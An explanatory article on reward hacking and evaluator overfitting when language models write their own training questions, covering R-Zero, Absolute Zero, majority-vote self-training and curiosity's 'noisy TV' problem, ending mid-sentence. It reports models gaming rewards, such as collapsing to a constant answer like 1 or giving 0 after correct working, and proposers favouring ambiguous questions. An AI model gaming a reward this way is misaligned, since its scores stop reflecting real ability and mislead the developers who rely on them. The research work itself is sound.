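# Reward hacking and evaluator overfitting when a model selects its own training prompts

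## How a model comes to choose its own training questions, and what can go wrong

Developers train language models to reason largely by giving them questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They then adjust the model so that answers that pass the check become more likely. People used to write or collect all of these questions, but since 2025 a growing family of methods has used a model to write them. One model writes questions and another answers them, or a single model plays both roles, and an automatic score determines which questions are used for training. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning over long texts, traces how it spread from programming tasks to games and AI agents.

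Developers let a model choose its own training questions partly because questions of the right difficulty are expensive to write, and an improving model soon outgrows them. They want questions that make the model better, but the training loop usually measures how often the model gets a question right. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a system that trains on formally verified programs, describes the central obstacle for such methods as finding a reliable reward signal that keeps errors from spreading and can't be gamed.

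Papers use different names for the parts of these systems. The *proposer* is the model, or role of a model, that writes or picks the questions; some papers call it the challenger, questioner, conjecturer or creator. The *solver* answers the questions and learns from the result. The *evaluator* is the program, proof checker, majority vote, reward model or judging model that does the automatic scoring. A question's *solve rate*, written *s* below, is the share of the solver's sampled attempts that the evaluator marks correct. The *selection signal* is the score that determines which questions earn the proposer a reward or enter training. It is separate from the score an answer gets.

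### Learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model produces several answers to one question, the evaluator scores each of them, and a training step changes the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, whereas older methods train a second network to estimate how well an answer should do. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, answer *i* with reward $R_i$ gets the "advantage"

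$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes an answer likelier, a negative one less likely.

For example, a model might attempt a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the seven wrong answers get about −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. This is why designers look for questions of medium difficulty.

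The waste can be large. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which chooses questions from an existing pool, gives the chance that a group of *G* attempts comes out all right or all wrong as $s^G + (1-s)^G$, where $s$ is the solver's solve rate on the question. With eight attempts, that chance is under 1% at a solve rate of 0.5, about 43% at 0.9, and about 92% at 0.99.

There is also a theoretical argument for choosing questions with middling solve rates. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on how much one training step can improve the model, and the bound is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which the paper calls learnability. Improvement must therefore be small when *s* is near 0 or 1, but it need not be large in between. The bound applies to the common variant of GRPO that skips dividing by the standard deviation, but not to GRPO as written above, where the division cancels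 the dependence on *s*. Favouring learnable questions also helped in the paper's experiments. On MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, it raised final test accuracy from 22.8% to 24.9% with one algorithm, and the run reached the ordinary method's best score in 3.2 times fewer steps. With GRPO, on a different pool of 57,000 questions, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 37.1%. These gains are modest, and they come from curated datasets with answer keys, where a middling solve rate usually means that a question is moderately hard.

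### The loop

A system that supplies its own questions repeats five steps.

1. The proposer produces a batch of candidate questions, often with a few earlier ones in its prompt as examples.
2. The solver attempts each question several times.
3. The evaluator scores the attempts, which gives every question a solve rate.
4. The selection signal turns the solve rate, sometimes with other checks, into a verdict on the question.
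5. Reinforcement learning updates the solver towards answers that scored well and the proposer towards questions that scored well. Then the cycle starts again.

Absolute Zero uses one model both to write questions and to answer them, and updates it on both tasks together. It checks answers to programming questions by running code. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, one to write questions and one to answer them, and trains them in turn. It grades answers by majority vote.

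Step 4 can act on training in two ways. A *gate* is a hard filter that decides whether a question enters the training pool. A reward for the proposer changes which questions it writes next. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) treat the gate and the reward as separate controls, and argue that earlier work tends to conflate them. Their gate comes before the solver's attempts because it checks only whether a proposed program runs and prints the same output twice. A gate that depends on the solve rate has to come after them.

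Choosing questions can mean writing new ones or picking them out of a pool. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), also treats generating data and selecting it as separate stages. Foster and colleagues only pick. They draw four times as many questions as a training batch needs, have the model try each one eight times, and keep the most learnable quarter. A method that only picks may use too many of the bad questions in its pool, but it cannot add to their number. A proposer that writes questions can keep producing more of whatever kind of text earns the score.

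### Three ways to score a question

Most systems compute the selection signal from the solve rate *s* alone, and three formulas are common. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − *s*, set to zero when all attempts fail or all succeed. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1 - 2|s - 1/2|$. Foster and colleagues use learnability, defined as *s*(1 − *s*).

| Solve rate *s* | $1 - s$, zero at both ends | $1 - 2\lvert s - 1/2\rvert$ | $s(1-s)$ |
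|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two formulas peak at a solve rate of one half and rank questions identically, but they differ in how steeply the score falls on either side of that peak. The formula 1 − *s* is highest for a question the solver gets right in only one of its attempts, but drops to zero if the solver never gets it right.

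*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that equally difficult tasks can differ in their training value, and all three miss this difference. A puzzle that exercises a useful skill and a tedious sum with many digits may both have a solve rate of one half, so any function of *s* gives them the same score.

Researchers were aiming tasks at the edge of a learner's ability before they applied the idea to language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, in simulated worlds. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what she did or, in worlds that can restart, repeat it. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes time $t_B$, Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where γ is a scaling factor. Alice's reward rises with Bob's time and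 falls with her own, so her best strategy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) used a success-rate gate instead. A generator network proposed positions for a simulated four-legged robot to reach, and learned from those the robot had reached between 10% and 90% of the time. They also tried selecting goals by learning progress, measured as the change in performance after an update, and the learning curves were very similar. This is decent evidence that an intermediate success rate can stand in for learning progress. However, it comes from navigation tasks, where a goal is a position on the floor and whether the robot reached it is unambiguous.

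In asymmetric self-play, Alice sets a task by doing it. This is another safeguard, because it ensures that every task she sets is possible when the environment can be reset. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applied the scheme to text, with a proposer that writes questions on a given topic for a solver. But the proposer can write a question that it cannot answer, or one that has no answer.

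### Proxy rewards and two kinds of error

A *proxy reward* is a measurable score used in place of the quality that designers really want. In Absolute Zero, for example, Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward in principle as the expected improvement from training on a task, but compute it as 1 − *s*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the proxy stood for. *Evaluator overfitting* is a narrower failure in which training fits the quirks and errors of one evaluator, so that its scores rise while independent measures do not. The model need not intend either, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the high score.

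The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for it systematically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, gave each one a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies, and optimised the proxies with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That figure counts any drop, however slight, in toy problems with randomly generated rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. But the shape of the curve does carry over, in that performance on the real goal can improve at first and then decline while the proxy keeps rising.

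When a model chooses its own questions, either the answers or the questions can be scored wrongly. If the evaluator marks a wrong answer as correct, the solver learns the mistake. If the selection signal gives a high value to a question that teaches nothing, the solver wastes effort on it and the proposer learns to write more like it. Checking answers perfectly does not prevent this second error, because a question with a correct answer key can still be useless as practice. An error in the answer key also distorts the question's score, because the solve rate is an average of answer scores. A broken question can therefore be scored as a useful one.

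### A thousand questions

A sensible-looking filter can raise the share of flawed questions in a training set. Suppose a proposer has written 1,000 questions. Of these, 600 are sound and easy, with a solve rate of 0.9, and 300 are sound with a solve rate of 0.5. The other 100 are ambiguous, like "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?", where both three and four are defensible. The solver gives each answer half the time and the evaluator accepts only one, so these too have a solve rate of 0.5. If the filter keeps questions with solve rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the band that R-Zero uses, it removes the 600 easy questions and keeps the other 400, which raises the ambiguous share from 10% to 25%.

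| Kind of question | Number | Solve rate | Admitted | Proposer's reward, $1 - 2\lvert s - 1/2\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy | 600 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sound, middling | 300 | 0.5 | 300 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |

The gate admits 400 questions, 100 of them flawed, so the flawed share rises from 10% to 25% before the proposer has learned anything. Real systems estimate solve rates from a few attempts, which lowers this share only slightly. With ten attempts per question, about 42 of the easy questions land in the band by chance and some of the others fall outside it, leaving roughly 89 flawed questions among 398, or 22%.

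The next step is to train the proposer. The average reward over the 1,000 questions is 0.52. Easy questions score 0.32 below that average, while sound questions of middling difficulty and ambiguous questions both score 0.48 above it. The update pushes up the probability of both higher-scoring kinds equally, because they earn the same reward. If the solver didn't change, the easy questions would gradually disappear and the share of flawed questions in the proposer's output would approach 25%, the same share as among the questions that the gate let through.

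The problem gets worse as the solver improves. Training on the 300 sound questions is supposed to raise their solve rate. If it rises to 0.9, their reward drops to 0.2. The ambiguous questions stay at a solve rate of 0.5 and keep earning the full reward, because better reasoning can't reveal which reading the answer key uses. The average reward is now 0.28. Every sound question falls below it and every ambiguous one is 0.72 above it, so the gate admits only the 100 flawed questions.

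A proposer can counter this drift by writing harder sound questions as fast as the solver masters the old ones. Evidence from fixed pools suggests this could be difficult, since Foster and colleagues found that learnable questions became harder to find as training went on. If the evaluator's key consistently favors one reading of the ambiguous questions, the solver may also settle on that reading. Those questions would then leave the band, but only because the solver had fitted the evaluator's bias, and a new kind of ambiguity would start the process again.

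The choice of formula changes which flawed questions score highest. Under 1 − *s*, a question with a wrong answer key that the solver matches by mistake once in ten attempts scores 0.9, while an ambiguous question that it matches half the time scores 0.5. The two formulas that peak at one half reverse this order, giving the question with the wrong key a low score and the ambiguous one the maximum. One of them, *s*(1 − *s*), is the variance of a coin flip that lands heads with probability *s*, so a question whose outcome is pure chance at even odds gets the highest possible score.

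Researchers on curiosity in artificial agents found the same attraction to randomness long ago. A simple way to make an agent explore is to reward it for errors in predicting what happens next, since errors tend to be large in unfamiliar places. But errors are also large wherever the world is random, and there they never shrink. The usual example is a "noisy TV", a screen showing unpredictable images that a curious agent never stops watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that such agents did surprisingly well in many video games, where the problem did not appear. To create it deliberately, they put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the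 channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal reliably. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the resulting behaviour as a reward-hacking policy. In text, the evenly split question plays the same role as the noisy TV.

The early remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. Error on noise doesn't keep falling, so the agent should stop seeking noise out. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared the two rewards in a grid world where some cells were predictable and others showed random pixels. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for raw error had a mean error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, about what pure noise would give, while the agent rewarded for improvement had 2.94. Rewarding improvement removed most of the harm in this test, but the agent guided by a noisy estimate of improvement still did worse than one that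 wandered at random with no curiosity reward, which reached 2.35.

Self-proposed training adds a difficulty that these older settings lacked. In the standard picture of Goodhart's law, one learner exploits a fixed proxy. Pu and colleagues point out that in self-proposed training the proposer and solver change together, and the proposer can produce material that speeds up the solver's failure.

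## Answers graded by majority vote: self-training and R-Zero

A mathematics question written by a model has no trusted answer. The easiest substitute is a majority vote, in which the solver attempts the question many times and its most common answer is treated as correct. Researchers call this answer a *pseudo-label* because nobody has checked it. R-Zero grades this way, so its results mix the effect of voting with the effect of letting a model write the questions. Experiments with fixed, human-written questions isolate the effect of voting.

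### Rewarding agreement on fixed questions

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the simplest version of majority-vote grading. At each training step they took 16 problems and sampled 32 answers to each from the current model. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise, regardless of the true answer. The updated model then supplied the votes for the next step. The method can work because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single attempt, so training a model towards its own consensus should usually move it towards the correct answers.

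Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it separately on three sets: 919 problems from past AIME papers (a US high-school contest), 12,000 problems from MATH, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They then tested it on other contest problems. At its best, training on majority-vote answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each set. With the AIME and MATH problems, it did about as well as training on the true answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually achieved.

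Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the run with true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the voting reward jumped, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the final answer 1. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Longer training on MATH also ended in collapse, as did a DAPO run with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

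A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so majority voting gives it the highest possible reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, worked through a chemistry problem to the correct mass of 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a mechanics problem. Both responses earned full reward because every attempt ended in 0, which made 0 the majority answer. The model could still work out the solutions, but training had changed the final answer it gave, which was the only part of the response being graded.

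Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the problems, with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this kept most of the gain. It does require some trusted answers.
- **Freezing the labels.** They had the original model vote on every problem once, before training, and kept those answers as the key throughout. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
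- **Using easy questions.** They kept only the third of the problems that the original model found easiest, judged either by true answers or by how strongly its attempts agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. However, the average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they note that collapse could still come with more training.

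The frozen labels are the most informative of the three. The original model's votes contain many errors, yet training on them did not cause a collapse. This suggests that the danger comes more from letting the model change the answer key by changing its answers than from errors in the key. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a related fix, having the model also vote on a rephrased version of each question. With this fix, voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, whereas it declined sharply with plain voting.

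### When agreement is a usable reward

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four rewards based on a model's confidence. They argue that all five sharpen the model, meaning that answers it already favours become more frequent, whether or not they are right.

For voting, the argument is short. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that match the majority, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the voting reward under that penalty, the new share would be

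$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each step multiplies the odds of giving the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, a share of 50% becomes 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Real training steps are much smaller, but they move the share in the same direction. As long as the leading answer stays in front, its share approaches 100%. The formula contains no term for correctness, so the outcome on any one question depends on whether the model's most common answer was right at the start.

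Their experiments on single problems fit this account. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. For 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. On the full DAPO set, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but later accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. He and colleagues then tuned the settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

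How long a model trained before failing depended heavily on the starting model. With the same voting reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a related Qwen model with further training did not fail during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also improved more from ordinary training with true answers.

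The size of the training set also mattered. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems individually without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat et al. saw something similar when they trained on the 30 problems of a single AIME year. For almost every problem, the model soon gave the same answer on every attempt, so the training signal vanished. A system that writes thousands of new questions each round has a large supply of fresh problems, which maintains the training signal and with it the pressure to find a shortcut that works on all of them.

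In the oddest result, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all of a model's initial majority answers were wrong, then trained the model on them. After 100 steps, the votes still didn't match the true answers, but the model had improved on two separate tests.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), two of whom also worked on R-Zero, offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the changes suggested by every question in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on how their errors add up across the batch. If the changes from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, the sum of *n* of them grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the changes from correct labels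 share a direction and their sum grows as *n*, so the correct labels dominate in a large batch.

They checked this by corrupting a reward based on true answers and comparing the resulting update with the original one. Their measure is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. Flipping 20% of the right-or-wrong verdicts at random gave 1.01 (the excess over 1 is sampling error). Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made the measure negative. Majority voting, whose errors were scattered much like the random ones, scored 0.997.

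This is good evidence that the share of wrong labels doesn't reliably indicate how much harm they do. But voting was still less effective than true answers for training a 4-billion-parameter model. After 20 steps, the model's accuracy on a 500-problem test, scored by majority answer, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated slightly faster across steps than chance would produce, and they used only questions that came from people.

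### How R-Zero writes and grades questions

R-Zero replaces the human questions. Huang and colleagues take its proposer and solver through repeated rounds of four stages.

1. **Train the proposer.** Its prompt asks for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver, held fixed, answers each proposed question ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question earns $1 - 2|p - 1/2|$, less a penalty for repetition. The proposer gets five updates.
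2. **Write a pool of questions.** The proposer, now held fixed, writes 8,000 candidates.
3. **Label and filter them.** The solver answers each candidate ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the question enters training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. **Train the solver.** The solver gets 15 updates on the surviving questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

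The repetition penalty uses BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Within each batch, the system groups questions that overlap closely by this measure. Each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question with no near-copies loses 1/128, or about 0.008, while each of 32 near-copies loses 0.25. The total can't go below zero, and a badly formatted question gets zero.

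The solve rate here measures agreement among the solver's answers. If the solver gives the same wrong answer in all ten attempts at a question, the solve rate is 1. If it answers correctly three times and gives the same wrong answer five times, the solve rate is 0.5.

R-Zero's filter discards the questions on which the model agrees with itself most, because they are considered too easy. Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on fixed questions, avoided collapse by doing the opposite and keeping the questions with the most agreement. R-Zero's filter also has a lower limit, which Huang and colleagues intend as quality control, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed.

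### A vote of five, three and two

Suppose the proposer writes a counting problem and the solver's ten answers are 12 five times, 18 three times and 24 twice. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label. Half of the answers match it, so *p* is 0.5 and the question earns the full uncertainty reward of 1. The question also passes the filter, because the number of matching answers is between three and seven.

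Now suppose the right answer is 18. The solver's true accuracy on this question is 30%, but the system records a solve rate of 50%. During training, the solver makes five new attempts at each question. If three attempts give 12, one gives 18 and one gives 24, the average reward is 0.6. Under GRPO, each 12 gets an advantage of about +0.82 and the correct 18 gets about −1.22, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

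Under the sharpening formula with β = 1, full optimisation would raise the share of the wrong answer, 12, from 50% to 73% and then 88%, while the share of 18 would fall from 30% to 16% and then 7%. Agreement would then be so high that the filter would reject the question in later rounds, and the system would have no chance to detect the error.

If the right answer is 12, the same procedure is useful practice. The vote doesn't show whether 12 is right, and the scoring rule favours questions with close votes.

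| Split of ten answers | Share matching the leader | Uncertainty reward | Lead over the runner-up | Enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | no |
| 8–2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 | no |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 | yes |
| 5–3–2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 4–3–3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | yes |
| 2–2–2–2–2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | no |

A question with a 5–5 split gets the highest reward even though its label is a random choice between two tied answers. In the 5–3–2 case, if one attempt had come out as 18 instead of 12, the two answers would have tied.

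An ambiguous question may lose its high score under this scheme. The answer key is the solver's own most common answer, so training tends to settle the solver on one reading of the question. The proposer then has to find a new source of disagreement.

### What R-Zero gained

The early results were good. Huang and colleagues report in the published abstract that Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 6.49 points over seven mathematics tests. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

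| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.57 | 26.34 |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 45.01 | 28.52 |
| R-Zero without the repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| R-Zero without the filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
| Full R-Zero | 49.07 | 31.15 |

The paper's main results table gives a slightly higher mathematics average for the full system, 49.93. The abstract also reports a 7.54-point gain on general reasoning, but the averages in the table differ by only 4.81 points.

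The solver achieved more than a third of its mathematics gain with an untrained proposer. When Huang and colleagues trained the proposer without the repetition penalty, the solver scored less than a point higher. Rewarding the proposer for questions that split the solver's answers therefore helped little unless something also kept the questions varied. Removing the filter hurt general reasoning more than mathematics, eliminating almost all of the general reasoning gain, which is consistent with the filter removing many broken questions. The comparisons have no error bars, so the smaller differences could be noise.

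Other models gained less. The mathematics average rose by 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, and by 2.7 and 2.1 points for two models descended from Llama. The 4B model's score rose by nearly 15 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but fell slightly on the 2025 AIME.

Training the same 4B model on human-labelled problems gives an average of about 50.5 on the seven tests, barely ahead of R-Zero's 49.93. The same pattern appeared with fixed questions, where voting worked about as well as true answers early on. Much of R-Zero's improvement may therefore be what almost any sensible mathematics training would bring out in this model, so it isn't clear evidence that the proposer found especially instructive problems.

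### The decline

Huang and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds on models of several sizes, and all of them eventually got worse, though the larger ones took longer to decline. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. The 4B model improved for three rounds and then dropped in the fourth. The paper's main tables report results after the third round, when the 4B model peaked.

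The drop was much milder than the collapse on fixed questions. The 4B model's mathematics average fell from 49.12 to 46.52, still about four points above the untrained model. R-Zero's rules help explain the difference. If the solver answered 1 to everything, every question would show perfect agreement, so the proposer would earn no reward and the filter would admit no questions. The labels also stay fixed during each block of 15 updates, so the solver can't raise its reward within a block by changing them. This is a partial version of the frozen-label remedy, because the solver votes again at the start of each round.

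The remaining kind of failure is slower. R-Zero's four rounds amount to only 60 solver updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' model took 400 to 600 to reach its peak on DAPO. The models and settings differ too much for a close comparison, but R-Zero's decline started early. Four rounds are too few to tell whether performance would recover, level off or keep falling, but a later rerun extended the loop to 15.

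### How often the labels were right

Wrong labels are the most obvious possible cause. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a fall in R-Zero's label accuracy from 79% to 63% over three rounds as evidence that errors grow as such a loop runs. The figures come from the R-Zero paper, and what they show depends on how Huang and colleagues measured them.

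They took 200 of the proposer's questions from each of the first three rounds, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them, and treated its answers as correct. Label accuracy is the share of pseudo-labels that matched those answers. In an appendix, they repeated this with Google's Gemini as the reference and added a fourth round. The results for the 4B model were noticeably worse.

| Round | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Solver's mathematics average |
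|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.52 |

With samples of 200, each GPT-4o figure has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, so a fall of 16 points is very unlikely to be chance. Both reference models show the same trend. The actual label accuracy is far less certain, because the two estimates for round three differ by 14 points. A reference model can make mistakes on hard problems, which would make correct labels look wrong. It can also share the solver's mistakes, or pick the same reading of an ambiguous question, which would make a bad label look right. The figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show how many of the questions had a single correct answer.

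Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions. A fixed copy of the solver, saved after the first round, scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third round's. The untrained model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the questions from rounds one, two and three. The third set was the hardest for both models, but difficulty did not clearly rise at every round.

The same decline appears with images. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had a model write questions about unlabelled pictures, used R-Zero's uncertainty reward, and kept questions with agreement between 25% and 75%. Label accuracy, estimated using ChatGLM-Flash, fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds. The 3-billion-parameter model's average test score was 30.6 before training and rose from 44.2 to 47.3 over the same rounds. Nearly half of the total rise came from a single yes-or-no test of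 visual errors. When Heakl and colleagues applied VisPlay to three newer models, the average score over ten tests rose or fell by at most 0.3 points. They were comparing VisPlay with their own system, but their result is still a reason to be cautious about the original gains.

Heakl and colleagues also provide the best direct check on voting. Their human raters found that 24% of the majority-vote labels were wrong across 500 questions about photographs, charts and diagrams. Fixed programs had generated these questions from descriptions of the images, without selecting for questions on which the solver's answers disagree. R-Zero's reward favours such questions, so its labels could well be worse.

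### Are wrong labels to blame?

The 4B solver kept improving while its labels got worse. By the Gemini measure, fewer than half of its third-round labels were right, yet that round produced its best score. This suggests that the harm from wrong labels is not simply proportional to their number.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing models. They found no single level of label accuracy at which performance starts to fall in every model. The 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model tolerated labels that were only 48.8% correct. They conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the decline. They suggest that a deeper cause may be a general deterioration from training on self-generated data, in which a model loses variety and amplifies its own biases.

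The first half of that argument is stronger than the second, but even the first half has a timing problem. The 70.6% figure appears to describe the data that the 0.6B model trained on up to its peak. The model got worse on the next round's labels, which were 53.4% correct. This makes the contrast with the 4B model smaller but doesn't remove it, because the 4B model improved on labels that were 48.8% correct. Still, the lack of a common threshold doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause, since larger models may tolerate more errors. He, Zuo and colleagues found large differences in how long models could train on majority votes before getting worse, even on identical questions, so there is no reason to expect one threshold for all models. Huang and colleagues proposed self-generated data as an explanation but did not test it separately.

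Another of their experiments suggests that inaccurate labels contribute to the decline. They made a single model both write and answer the questions. Its first-round labels were 63.4% correct, against 71.0% with two separate models, and they were less accurate in every later round too. Its mathematics score peaked after the first round, earlier than with two models, and then fell steadily. But sharing one set of weights also changes which questions the model writes and how the two kinds of training interfere, so the labels may not be responsible for the earlier decline. Between the third and fourth rounds, label accuracy rose slightly, from 32.6% to 33.8%, but the score still dropped by 1.7 points.

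Wilson and colleagues' result suggests that the harm from wrong labels depends more on whether the errors have something in common than on how many there are. Scattered errors largely cancel, but errors that follow a shared rule can turn the whole update in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues found scattered errors on human-written problems from many sources. R-Zero's questions all come from one proposer, which training has pushed towards questions on which one particular solver's answers disagree. If the proposer finds a type of problem on which the solver makes a characteristic mistake, it will produce more of that type, and the errors will push the update in the same direction. Label errors could therefore do serious harm in R-Zero while doing little on fixed questions. This is plausible, but none of these papers measured how similar the errors are on self-written questions.

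The evidence therefore does not show how much of the decline is due to the labels. It does rule out the simplest explanation, that performance falls because label accuracy drops below some critical level. Wrong labels probably contribute, and more so when the same kind of error recurs. Huang and colleagues do not report the most direct test, which would be to keep R-Zero's questions, replace the pseudo-labels with reliable answers and see whether the fourth-round drop disappears.

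If the drop remained, the questions would be the likely cause, and the ablations already give some reason to suspect them. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score more than removing the filter did. R-Zero's penalty uses BLEU, which compares only word sequences, so a proposer can avoid it by rewording one problem many times. Some later systems give the proposer documents or human-written examples.

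## Questions that differ in wording but not in substance

Training can lower a repetition penalty without making the questions more varied. R-Zero's proposer can reword the same problem. It can also return to themes from earlier rounds, because the penalty covers only the current batch.

These two questions show how little the wording can matter:

> A farm has 30 hens and goats, with 84 legs between them. How many are goats?
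>
> A kiosk sold 30 postcards and maps for £84. Postcards cost £2 and maps £4. How many maps did it sell?

The answer to both is 12, by the same reasoning. If all 30 were hens, or postcards, the total would be 60. The real total is 24 higher, and each goat or map adds 2. The questions share no three-word sequence, so a penalty based on wording treats them as different, even though a solver that can do one learns almost nothing from the other.

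### Comparing solutions instead of wording

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, call this problem the "diversity illusion". To measure it, they have a coding model write a short Python program that solves each question. The program takes the question's numbers as inputs and uses letters in place of words like "apples". A second model converts the program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. The farm and kiosk questions should therefore have similar embeddings.

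In an R-Zero run, the wording penalty fell while questions became more similar, both to others in the same round and to earlier ones. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

Those percentages overstate literal repetition. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they use the same technique, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The stock of earlier questions also grows every round, so the percentages would probably rise somewhat even if the proposer stayed the same. Some duplicates are harder to dispute, such as a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, which appeared in three versions that differed only in phrasing.

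Their system, R-Diverse, replaces BLEU with the program comparison and keeps a memory of accepted questions from all earlier rounds. Each new question pays an extra penalty

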